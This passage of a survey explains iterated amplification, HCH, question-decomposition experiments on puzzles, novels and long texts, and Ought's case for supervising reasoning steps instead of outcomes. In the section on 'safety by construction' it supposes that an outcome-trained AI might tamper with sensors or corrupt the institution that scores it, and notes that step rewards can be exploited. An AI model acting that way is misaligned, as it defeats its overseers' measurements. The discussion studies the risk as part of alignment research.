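| 1 | 8 × 19 | 8 × 10 = 80 and 8 × 9 = 72 | 152 |
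| 1 | 30 × 9 | 3 × 9 = 27, then times 10 | 270 |
| 2 | 80 × 19 | 8 × 19 = 152, then times 10 | 1,520 |
| 2 | 300 × 9 | 30 × 9 = 270, then times 10 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 84 × 19 | 80 × 19 = 1,520 and 4 × 19 = 76 | 1,596 |
| 3 | 300 × 19 | 300 × 10 = 3,000 and 300 × 9 = 2,700 | 5,700 |
| 4 | 384 × 19 | 300 × 19 = 5,700 and 84 × 19 = 1,596 | 7,296 |

Working out the third column is amplification, and training M to give the fourth column directly is distillation. In practice, each round would contain many products of similar difficulty, so that M learns a general ability instead of memorising a list. M builds the answer to 384 × 19 from its own earlier answers, without anyone supplying it, so any mistake in 4 × 19 would carry over into the total.

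Evans and colleagues never ran this example, and they expected it to fail with an ordinary small network. Such a network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step even from correct answers, and learning from its own answers is generally harder. A better network would only postpone the problem, because the full tree of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the question, and there is no general way to compress an exponential amount of work into one call.

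### The limit: a person consulting endless copies of themselves

If training worked perfectly and went on forever, X would approach an idealised process that Christiano named HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best precise definition available of a person's enlightened judgment, though he said it had plenty of problems.

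No real model can be expected to reach this limit, because HCH may use unlimited work on a question, while a trained network does a limited amount of calculation for each answer. Some questions have shortcuts. Adding the whole numbers from one to a million would take an enormous tree, but a schoolbook formula gives the total in one line. Other questions may have no shortcut. A real version of HCH would also have to replace Hugh with a prediction of Hugh, and it could never be more capable than the predictor. Christiano suspected that a version built on prediction alone would be less capable than the predictor.

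The definition also has a gap. A commenter on the essay noted that HCH is a fixed point, meaning it is defined by being consistent with itself, and that many different machines might meet that definition. If Hugh always asks the machine his question and repeats its reply, then a machine that always answers "seven" behaves exactly as Hugh would, and so does one that always answers "eight". A tree of limited depth avoids this problem because the people at the bottom have no machine and must think for themselves. Iterated amplification also starts from the bottom, with the answers H can give unaided.

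Christiano and colleagues wrote that, if all went well, a model trained with their method would approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H, which falls short of the ideal.

### Five puzzles with known answers

To test whether the training would work, Christiano and colleagues chose five puzzles from computer science and pretended not to know how to solve them directly. A hand-written program played the part of H. In permutation powering, the easiest of the puzzles to follow, a fixed rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where a given item ends up after, for example, 13 applications. H asks where six applications lead, asks where six more lead from there, and then looks up the last step.

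| Puzzle | What the question asks | How H splits it | Calls to H during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many steps? | Takes half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier ones? | Evaluates the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing a point? | Finds a point nearer the label and asks about that | 20,000 |
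| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Finds the first step, then asks for the remaining distance | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fills the first blank with 0, then with 1, and adds | 10,000 |

X never received a correct answer to a full-sized question. But H could ask what the paper calls primitive questions, such as where one step leads, and always received the true answer. The puzzles started at size 8 and grew, up to size 64, whenever X could predict at least 85 percent of its training answers.

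X solved all five puzzles almost as quickly as an identical model trained on correct answers. This was all Christiano and colleagues had hoped for, since they wanted to match ordinary training with less information.

Amplification needed far less input from H. It required between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, which a human expert could conceivably provide, whereas the ordinary model required tens of millions of labelled examples. X needed no less training, but H′ and X generated the vast numbers of answers it trained on. Generating these answers took about as much computation as learning from them, so the method used roughly twice as much computation per question.

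The experiments simplified the method in many ways. A program split the questions, so the results don't show whether people can break down interesting problems or whether a model could learn their messier ways of doing it. Real tasks would probably need far more demonstrations, because imitating a person might require a good language model. A computer can check the answers to all five puzzles, which made them convenient to study but unlike the tasks that motivated the method. X learned by imitation, but many important uses would probably require training it to maximise a reward. Christiano and colleagues also knew exactly how H would split each puzzle, so they could choose a range of training questions that covered the subquestions from the start. OpenAI said it planned to use real people later.

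### How small errors grow

The experiments also showed how errors pass from level to level. X was always less accurate than the combination it imitated. The combination was slightly less accurate on questions of a given depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct replies to produce one correct answer. The losses stayed small on these puzzles, partly because primitive questions always got true answers and each puzzle followed an exact rule.

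Real subquestions offer no such help. Suppose that X answers each question at the bottom of a tree, called a leaf, correctly 99 percent of the time, that the errors are independent, and that one wrong leaf makes the final answer wrong. With n leaves, the chance of a correct final answer is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90 percent for ten leaves and 0.004 percent, or roughly one in 23,000, for a thousand.

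Expanding one level at a time does not avoid this. If every new answer relies on two earlier ones and training passes mistakes on unchanged, then after six rounds each answer depends on 64 original ones. Accuracy falls from 99 to 53 percent, even though nobody ran a tree with 64 leaves. A single mistake matters less for some questions than for others. An average of a hundred estimates hardly moves when one estimate is a little off, but a proof or a security review may fail because of one bad step.

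The standard remedy is to have several copies of X answer each leaf question and take the majority answer. With three copies, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time. The table shows how often all the leaf answers are right.

| Leaves | One copy per leaf | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.7% | 99.99% |
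| 100 | 36.6% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74.2% | 99.0% |

Five times the work turns near-certain failure into near-certain success only if the copies make their mistakes independently. Suppose half of the 1 percent error rate comes from a misconception that every copy shares. Voting then can't bring the error below 0.5 percent, and a tree with a thousand leaves succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. Copies of one model have the same training, so they will tend to share its misconceptions. Using different models may help less than it appears to. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure of how much language models' mistakes overlap beyond chance, and reports that the overlap grows as models become more capable.

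Voting also requires answers that can match. Three copies can agree on 76, but three good plans for a bus network may have nothing in common. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't recognise each other's good answers, voting does not reduce the 1 percent risk of a bad answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* deals with a related problem by combining several models, more than half of which must be sound. Its guarantees depend on how much the sound models' answers overlap, and the method declines to answer when they overlap too little. In a tree, the worker above must then deal with a missing subanswer.

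*Universality and security amplification*, an essay from the same group of writings as HCH, distinguishes random failures from failures caused by a situation. If each member of a large group has a destructive impulse one day in a million, two of them are very unlikely to have it on the same day, and the others can step in. But adding readers doesn't help when a question misleads everyone who reads it.

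Checking can catch some mistakes with less work than repetition. In the multiplication example, a worker could add up the digits of each number until one digit is left. This turns 384 into 6 and 19 into 1, so the product has to reduce to 6, and 7,296 does. The test catches about eight out of nine random errors. If workers redo every product that fails it, a thousand leaves that are each 99 percent reliable would all be right about a third of the time, compared with one time in 23,000 without the test. But the test can't detect swapped digits, so 7,926 also passes. The hand-written H for the shortest-path puzzle contained checks of this sort. When X proposed a first step that was not connected to the starting point, H could return a question mark instead of building on it. No equally easy test is available for the risks in a long design document.

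Distillation can also remove errors if they follow no pattern. If the combination answers 4 × 19 with 76 in 95 cases out of 100 and with scattered wrong numbers in the rest, 76 is still the best prediction, and a model trained on all hundred answers will learn it. But if H′ makes a consistent mistake, such as always failing to carry the tens, the model will learn that mistake.

Christiano funded a small project to study this. *Announcing the Farlamp project* lays out a plan to take the 2018 system, deliberately introduce failures in its overseer (the combination that X learns from), and measure whether amplification and distillation raise or lower the failure rate. In the first experiments, which used a tiny model on easy tasks, X learned to be more reliable than its overseer. It had always been less accurate than its overseer in the original experiments, which had no deliberate failures.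 The experimenter found this encouraging but warned that the runs had yielded few insights and that mistakes had made some of the other results useless. The project was also meant to test reinforcement learning, in which X might find and exploit the overseer's errors. The experimenter left the field in 2020, and the project's public files describe how the reinforcement learning version might work but list no report of results from it.

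*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives theoretical estimates of how often longer chains of supervision succeed when each system oversees a stronger one. It counts iterated amplification among the main oversight techniques. In its numerical examples, the success rate is below 52 percent when the top system is 400 Elo points stronger than the original overseer, and lower still for larger gaps. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. The estimates come from a general model of oversight, so they do not show how the 2018 algorithm would perform.

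### What AlphaGo Zero has that amplification lacks

Much of the optimism about iterated amplification came from its resemblance to the method behind AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's already highly successful program for playing the board game Go. The program uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win. Before each move, it runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores promising continuations and evaluates the positions they lead to. The network then trains to suggest the move that the search selected. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate. Researchers call this pattern expert iteration. In October 2017, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano treated the search as amplification and the training as distillation.

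The comparison also softens the objection about exponential trees. AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess and shogi, compresses an exponentially large tree of possible games into one network. Evans and colleagues note that the network doesn't play perfectly, but that it plays impressively by human standards and becomes formidable when combined with search. Distillation can therefore be very useful even when it falls far short of its theoretical limit.

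Go, however, has rules that determine the winner. Even a game between two players who move at random ends with a winner, and that result corrects the network's estimates. OpenAI said that expert iteration strengthens an existing training signal, while amplification has to build one from scratch. If X and H′ gradually come to share a misunderstanding of what makes a transit system good, there is no final score to reveal it. In reply to a comment on his essay, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for running experiments.

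In those experiments, training was stable without an external objective on five puzzles. To help keep it stable, Christiano and colleagues generated the training answers with an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one. The puzzles were also grounded in true facts that H could always look up. For questions about policy or design, H would have far fewer facts that settle the answer.

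Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people usually judge a Go program only by how well it plays, without separating its ability from its aims. A question-answering system, however, could become more capable while its answers served the wrong purpose. Christiano hoped that having a system "think longer" would be a safer way to improve it than searching for whatever achieves a simple goal, provided that the system's aims were close enough to the right ones at the start. AlphaGo Zero's success can't test that hope, because the only aim in Go is to win.

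### Three projects proposed in 2019

In July 2019 Evans and colleagues proposed three projects that would take the next step and try richer problems. They were not working on the projects themselves and hoped others would take them up. Christiano and colleagues had trained a separate model for each puzzle, and each model split its puzzle into smaller versions of the same puzzle. The new projects called for one model that could split problems in many different ways.

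The project on mathematics would use school problems written in ordinary language. To find the slope of a complicated function at one point, a model might first simplify the function, then differentiate it, and then put in the number. An ordinary model trained on a large set of such problems got 76 percent right on problems like those it had trained on and 50 percent on problems with larger numbers or otherwise beyond that range. Evans and colleagues thought that splitting problems when the model is used, as well as during training, might help most with the second kind. They suggested starting with splits produced by a program and collecting human ones later. People would probably need training to split problems well, because their usual way of solving a problem is unlikely to give the most useful pieces.

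Another project would train a model on the inner workings of computer programs, which already break large jobs into smaller procedures. The model would see which procedures call which, and distillation would train it to replace a long computation with a single step. Evans and colleagues expected this to be difficult because a distilled program will make some errors, usually larger ones on unfamiliar inputs. Those errors would disrupt both later training and the finished system.

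The remaining project addressed that problem. A model trained by amplification can answer a question quickly, by replying at once, or slowly, by splitting the question and calling itself several times. A system could use the fast method when the model is confident and the slow one when it is not. This saves effort on easy questions and avoids relying on distillation where it has probably failed. But if the model is confident in a wrong answer, the system would skip the slow method when it is needed. The approach therefore works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time.

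## Language models fine-tuned to answer by parts

In the 2018 experiments, a short hand-written program split every puzzle in the same way. Nobody can write such a program for questions in ordinary language, so a model has to learn what the parts are. By 2019, language models were just good enough for researchers to try this.

### Learning to split a question

Ought made an early attempt with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. It tested the system on Complex Web Questions, a collection of factual questions that each take several steps to answer, such as what role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*. The system split each question, looked up the subquestions on Google and combined the results. Ought reported that the system answered about 30 percent of the questions correctly.

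GPT-2 had more trouble with estimation questions like the one about the frog. It could learn from people's breakdowns only when they followed a rigid format, with one line for each quantity and a final line for the arithmetic. Even then, its steps matched the human ones 15 percent of the time. This figure slightly understates its performance, since a breakdown can differ from the human one and still be sensible. Ought called the two results weak initial evidence that fine-tuning might work.

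Demonstrations of how to split questions are also tedious to write, and Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) did without them in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*. They collected about ten million simple questions, mostly from web pages. For each hard question, a program picked two simple ones that resembled it but not each other. These pairs were rough and often concerned the wrong people or places. They then trained a model to turn hard questions into pairs and pairs back into hard questions, much as some translation systems learn from texts in two languages that are not translations of each other.

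One of their examples is "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?" The question comes with ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, most of them irrelevant. The system uses a different model for each of three steps:

1. The first model splits the question into "Who is Annie Morton?" and "When was Terry Richardson born?"
2. The second model, trained only on simple questions, finds a sentence that answers each one. Annie Morton is an American model born on 8 October 1970. Terry Richardson is an English footballer born on 26 July 1999.
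3. The third model reads the original question and paragraphs together with the subquestions and the two sentences, and answers "Annie Morton".

The answer follows from the two sentences, but it is probably wrong. An American fashion photographer born in 1965 is also called Terry Richardson, and a question that pairs the name with a fashion model more likely refers to him. The second subquestion doesn't mention Morton, so it doesn't indicate which Richardson to look for. Perez and colleagues use the example to illustrate how splitting helps and do not mention the photographer.

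The question comes from HotpotQA, a benchmark that scores answers by how much their words overlap with a reference answer. Splitting raised the score from 77.0 to 80.1 out of 100. On a version with extra paragraphs designed to defeat shortcuts, it rose by 11 points to 76.2. Perez and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out where the gain came from. When the third model received the subquestions without their answers, it scored 76.9, no better than without splitting. When it received the retrieved sentences without the subquestions, it scored 80.2. Splitting therefore helped by drawing attention to the right sentences, and the subquestions added nothing once the third model had those sentences.

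### Cutting a novel into 200 passages

OpenAI's next experiment was on summarising whole novels. People take far longer to judge such a summary than to check an answer about two birthdays, which anyone can do by reading ten paragraphs. The paper's lead authors, Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang, had both helped Ought, Wu by fine-tuning GPT-2 and Ouyang by commenting on its experiments. Christiano and Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at OpenAI, managed the team.

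*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses GPT-3 to summarise whole books. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed program therefore cuts each book into passages, where possible at chapter breaks or other gaps in the text. The model summarises each passage, then groups of those summaries, and continues until one summary covers the book.

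| Level | What the model summarises | Number in a typical book | Maximum length of each summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries of passages | 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | A few | 384 tokens |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 1 | 384 tokens |

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit. This relaxes the isolation that Ought imposed on its workers, although the model still gets no information about later parts of the book.

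Every task in the tree is to summarise some text, so one model can do them all. Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for levels 0 and 1 and found that a single model worked better. They describe the system as a form of iterated amplification with two parts missing. The model never learns to split the text, because the program does that, and they did not train a further model to summarise a book in one step, which would have required it to read the whole book at once.

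### Why the labellers did not need to read the book

To produce training data, the system uses the best available model to build a tree of summaries for a book, then picks one node, meaning one summary to be written. It shows the input for that node to a labeller, a person paid to write or judge summaries. The labeller either writes a summary for the model to imitate or chooses the better of two that the model has written. The model then learns from the choices by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a penalty for becoming too different from the model it was before this training.

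Labellers judge a summary only against the text the model was given. At level 0 this is a passage that takes about two and a half minutes to read, and at level 1 it is a page or two of the model's own earlier summaries. Writing a summary of a passage took another four minutes, and comparing two summaries took a minute and a half. Reading a whole book took more than twelve hours on average, and summarising it took over an hour more. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time they spent on 100,000 labels would have been enough to summarise at most 2,000 books.

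At the upper levels, labellers had to treat the model's own summaries as the truth. If the summary of a passage named the wrong murderer, the summary above it had to repeat the mistake to count as accurate. Wu and colleagues wanted to let the labellers and the model consult the original text, but GPT-3's small capacity and the extra complexity ruled it out. The rewards were also local, so a passage summary got no reward for including a detail that the final summary would need.

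The researchers trained the model from the bottom up, first on the opening passages of books, then on the first group of passages and the summary that combines them, and finally on the full tree of summaries. Starting at the top would have wasted the labellers' time, because nobody can write a good summary from incoherent summaries of the parts. Each round of training still changed the model's summaries of passages, so at higher levels the model kept receiving inputs unlike those it had trained on.

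### How the summaries scored

For the main test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. All were too new to have been in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the model's summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7.

The best version of the largest model got a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 percent. Human-written summaries average about a 6, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). Most of the model's summaries scored much lower, and they often read like a list of events. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on imitation alone, but the model's average stayed well below the human one.

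Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because they inherit the errors of every level below. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary above it did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. It is encouraging that practice on small pieces carried over to books of any length, but feedback on the upper levels should have helped too, and it didn't. The last full-tree model did worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggested several possible causes, including poor inputs at the upper levels, but had no good explanation for the decline and could not rule out a bug.

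### What got lost between the pieces

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model was given only that passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

A worse case comes from a summary of *In an Instant*, a novel by Suzanne Redfearn about a girl called Finn who dies in a road accident and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. The model's summary never mentions Finn. In the summary, the crash kills her friend Mo, but two paragraphs later Mo is at a wedding and notices that her mother is standing alone. Each statement could pass as a summary of its own part of the book. The labellers gave the whole summary 2 out of 7.

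Labellers most often reported that the model confused characters with one another. They also complained that it missed the point of a book, as when a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out that he became president. Wu and colleagues also expected the model to struggle with mysteries, where the importance of an early detail becomes clear only at the end, and with love or resentment that builds up through hints too small for any chapter summary to include. Dividing the book in a better way would not necessarily help with such hints, because no single piece contains enough of them. The six non-fiction books in the test did better than most of the novels, taking five of the top seven places.

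When context was missing, the model sometimes supplied it from memory. Wu and colleagues renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, including the villain Voldemort, but the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

A small side experiment suggests that part of the problem was that the model wasn't told what each summary was for. For each of 100 questions about books and film scripts, the researchers added the question to the instructions at every node so that the model could select relevant details. They judged that 29 of the resulting summaries contained a correct answer, compared with 10 when the model summarised without the question. This method requires a complete new tree of summaries for every question. Shi and colleagues later made a similar change for the people in their study.

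### Too early for GPT-3

After GPT-4 came out, Christiano wrote that pursuing decomposition with GPT-3 had been premature, because the approach benefits a lot from scale. The book project at least partly supports this view. With a model that could take in more text, the program could have divided the book into longer passages, and the labellers and the model could have gone back to the original when a summary made no sense.

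He didn't think the idea had failed. He described decomposition as core to the default approach to alignment at all the AI labs, so he thought researchers elsewhere, who have less computing power, should emphasise it less. He gave no examples and had left OpenAI by then, so his description of the labs is a well-informed outsider's impression. He also pointed out that everyone who builds AI systems wants to turn more computation into better thinking, so decomposition might progress even if nobody worked on it for the sake of safety.

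### Models that divide their own work

Much of the recent research comes from people who simply want better answers. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that improve a model's accuracy by using more computation on each question, and sorts them by how they arrange the subproblems. A model can solve the parts one after another, work on several at once, or explore a branching tree. As in amplification, early errors carry forward, and voting fails when a mistake is common.

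The survey also separates methods in which people fix the steps in advance, as OpenAI did for books, from those in which the model chooses them. Fixed steps require less computation and are more predictable. A model can choose steps that suit the question better, but Yang and colleagues warn that it may leave out a necessary step or add irrelevant ones.

Like the book summariser, a prominent design of the second kind, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is meant for text too long for a model to read. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the text in a programming environment rather than in the model's input, and give the model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model writes short programs to search the text and split it up. Those programs can call a language model on each piece, thousands of times if necessary,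 and store the replies. The first model sees only a short extract of whatever its programs print, so it has to rely on stored results and further calls.

At depth 1, the calls go to an ordinary language model. At depth 2 or 3, they can go to further systems of the same kind, which split their own pieces further. At depth 0, the first model can still write programs to examine the text but cannot call another model. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the second half of 2025, with a smaller version of it answering the calls.

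| Set-up | Questions about a code base | Questions across 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting entries | Comparing pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the text directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 (programs only) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Decomposition explains little of the improvement in the first two columns. Most of that improvement appears at depth 0, where no part of the question goes to another model. The document collections and some of the code bases were far too long for GPT-5 to read. OpenCode, an existing coding assistant, scored 94 on the document questions after the researchers put the documents in a file for it.

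The other two tests differ in requiring a judgment about nearly every entry. In the counting test, for instance, one task is to say whether a certain type of question is more common than another in a long list, and a program can't tell the types apart without calling a model. These calls raised the score on that test from 36 to 56. On the pairs test, which needs the most work, every added level helped. But the pairs test has only 20 questions and the counting test has 50, so a difference of two points on the counting test is about one question.

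Most of these results come from prompting alone. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 recordings of a much larger model using the same system. Its scores rose by a median of 28 percent across the four tests, although the recordings came from unrelated tasks. They trained it only for the first model's job of writing programs and making calls, because they reasoned that any good general model can answer a well-posed subquestion. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues had similarly expected that learning to split questions would take much less data than learning to answer them.

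*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies training models for a stricter setup, similar to Ought's workspaces, in which each call receives only its own subproblem and returns only its answer.

### When splitting makes answers worse

Wang (2026) tried to reproduce the results in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, with mixed success. Wang ran the system with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on the counting test and on a much easier test that required finding a single phrase in a long text. Both models found the phrase every time when they read the text directly. At depth 1, DeepSeek's score fell to 85 percent and Kimi's to 90. At depth 2, DeepSeek scored 70 percent and took almost six minutes per question instead of under four seconds.

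On the counting test, DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 42.1 at depth 1, then fell to 33.7 at depth 2. Kimi's score fell from 86.6 unaided to 60 at depth 1 and 55 at depth 2. DeepSeek's rise from zero is less impressive than it looks, because Wang reports that an early run in which it read the text directly also scored zero. Inspection showed that it had found the answers in that run but had written long explanations instead of using the required format. Each score comes from one run of 20 questions.

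These results are partly compatible with the earlier ones. Wang's texts for the counting test had at most about 65,000 tokens, half the length of those given to GPT-5, and Kimi could evidently handle them whole. Splitting a text that a model can already read well adds chances for error without giving the model anything it lacked. The results do conflict on depth, since further levels mostly helped GPT-5 but made both open models worse on the counting test, perhaps because a weaker model loses track of its own calls more easily. In one case DeepSeek had to find "special magic numbers" hidden in a text. At depth 2 it instead listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. As with Voldemort, the system had lost track of the text and answered from memory.

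### Better answers and easier checking

Zhang et al. and Wang measured whether the final answers were right, using tests with known answers. Ought and OpenAI also wanted to make answers easier for people to check, which greater accuracy does not guarantee.

Splitting a question into parts leaves a record that a single answer lacks. Someone who sees only "Annie Morton" has no reason to doubt it, but a reader who expected a photographer can spot the mistake in the sentence about an English footballer. Wu and colleagues make the same case for their tree of summaries. A reader surprised by a proposal in the summary of *Pride and Prejudice* can trace it to the original passage and see that it was an invitation to dance. A separate problem is that the steps a model writes out may not be the ones that produced its answer.

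The record is less useful for finding omissions, because a missed clue does not appear in it. It can also be far too long to read. For example, comparing every pair in a list of 1,000 entries takes 499,500 comparisons. A person could read the short program that generated them and check a random sample, but even if 100 sampled comparisons contained no errors, the error rate could still be nearly 3 percent, or about 15,000 mistakes.

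Few of these experiments used people as checkers. The study by Shi and colleagues did, and the overall gain was small. The book project could have tested the idea directly, since it had hundreds of thousands of words of source text and labellers who were used to judging small pieces. It could have given some labellers the tree of summaries without the book, then compared their ratings of the final summary with those of people who had read the book. But the published ratings of whole-book summaries all come from people who had read the books.

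## Supervising each step of the reasoning

A record of subquestions is a safeguard only if someone judges the steps and the model relied on them. Ought made judging the steps central to its case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (April 2022), which places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome supervision to process supervision. In outcome supervision, developers adjust a whole system until its final results score well. In process supervision, they build the system from steps that people understand and judge each step by whether it is the right thing to do at that point.

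A school algebra problem shows the difference. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? Suppose a model writes this solution:

| Step | What the model writes | Judgment of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7 | Correct |
| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7) | Correct |
| 3 | So 5x = 6x − 7 | Wrong, because 2 × 7 is 14 |
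| 4 | So x = 7 | Follows from step 3 |
| 5 | The fraction 2/5 has a 2 on top, so the numerator is 2 × 7 = 14 | Wrong |

The right answer happens to be 14. A program that checks only the last line would mark the solution correct, and training would reinforce both mistakes. A person labelling the steps would mark step 3 as wrong.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process and outcome supervision formally. An attempt has H steps, and step h earns a reward r_h. Process supervision reveals every reward, while outcome supervision reveals only their sum. A learner who sees a total of 3 out of 5 can't tell which two steps to change.

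### Why Ought preferred to judge the steps

People often trust a result because they understand how it was produced. In Ought's example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for the same reason. Someone wondering whether to take iron supplements could have a system narrow the question, search for studies, discard those with a high risk of bias or the wrong kind of participants, and combine the rest. They could judge each step without learning whether the supplements helped.

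Process supervision matters most where outcomes arrive late or never. It could take thirty years to learn whether a forecast about a vaccine's long-term effects was right, which is too long to wait for feedback. Feedback is plentiful for holding people's attention or persuading them in a short conversation, so Ought feared that AI would get good at those tasks well before it could help with policy or long-range planning. For an AI that advises on business decisions, outcome supervision would reward choices that made money, while process supervision would reward choices that a supervisor with good analytical tools endorsed beforehand.

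Ought also argued that supervising each step makes a system safer, and called this "safety by construction". A capable enough system trained on outcomes might find it easier to tamper with the sensors or corrupt the institution that produces the score than to do the job. If each component is trained only on its own small task, the final score gives no component a reason to do this.

The argument assumes that long tasks can be divided into short ones that make sense on their own, but Ought's trials with people had not settled whether they can. It also assumes that the judge of each step is hard to fool, because a person who rewards steps for looking plausible recreates the original problem on a smaller scale. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, rewards for intermediate steps are harder to collect than rewards for results and easier to exploit if developers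 specify them badly.

### Why end-to-end training might win anyway

Ought did not expect process supervision to prevail on its merits. Once developers have built a system from understandable parts, they can measure how well the whole performs and adjust every part to raise the score. This nearly always works, but the parts gradually lose their separate meanings. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has three neural networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. Because all three are trained together to maximise wins, that network does not have to represent the game in a way a person would recognise.

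In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones. Ought thought process-based systems were still ahead in 2022, mainly because most software used little machine learning. It hoped that an advanced process-based system could stay process-based by rejecting changes that improved a score but blurred the roles of its parts. It conceded that this depended on a fairly clear distinction between process-based and outcome-based components. Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) predicted that without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision" on performance.

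### Finding the step that failed

Ought built such tools and used them on Elicit, its research assistant. Elicit answered questions about scientific papers by ranking the paragraphs of a paper and passing the best one to a version of GPT-3. When an answer was wrong, a developer needed to know whether the system had picked the wrong paragraph or misread the right one.

The Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) records the function calls in a program that uses language models, including each prompt and reply, and displays them as a tree that a developer can open at any point. A run may contain thousands of model calls, so ICE can also list every call to one function side by side.

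Reppert and colleagues used ICE in a loop they called iterated decomposition:

1. Split the task into a few subtasks that a model can attempt.
2. Run the program on papers for which people have written reference answers.
3. Score the results.
4. Trace each wrong answer to the step that caused it.
5. Split that step further, or give it more context or a better prompt, and run the program again.

### Did the trial use a placebo?

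One task was to decide whether a clinical trial gave its control group a placebo and, if so, to describe it. Elicit's original method correctly decided whether there was a placebo in 71 percent of 48 trials. All 14 errors were on trials that did use a placebo. In ten of them, the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of one. In the other four, the paragraph mentioned the placebo without fully describing it, and the model failed to conclude that the trial had used one.

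The researchers therefore replaced the single lookup with two methods. The first was to identify the trial's arms (the groups that received different treatments) and check whether any looked like a placebo group. The second was to ask what each paragraph indicated and combine the answers. The table shows a simplified run on a trial that gave communities in three African countries either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo.

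| Step | Reply |
|---|---|
| What were the trial arms? | Azithromycin and placebo |
| What did each arm receive? | The antibiotic, or the same liquid without it in an identical bottle |
| Does either arm look like a placebo? | Yes |
| Could participants tell which arm they were in? | Yes |
| Conclusion from the arms | Unclear |
| Does each paragraph indicate a placebo? | Yes for one, unclear for another, and so on |
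| Conclusion from the paragraphs | Yes |
| Combined answer | Yes |

The fourth reply looks wrong, since the bottles and labels were identical. It changed a correct finding to "unclear", and the final answer was right only because of the second line of inquiry. Whenever the first line of inquiry turned up a possible placebo, it ended with the conclusion that participants might be able to identify their group, so it contributed almost nothing. A developer could see this problem in the record, but not from the final accuracy of 98 percent.

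Reppert and colleagues repeated the loop on questions about how participants moved through a trial. They then applied the resulting method, without redesigning it, to papers about language processing. All scores come from papers they had set aside for testing.

| Task | Answers tested | Original method | Final method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What the placebo was | 20 | 25% | 65% |
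| Which experiments a paper describes | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which arms each experiment had | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well participants followed the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

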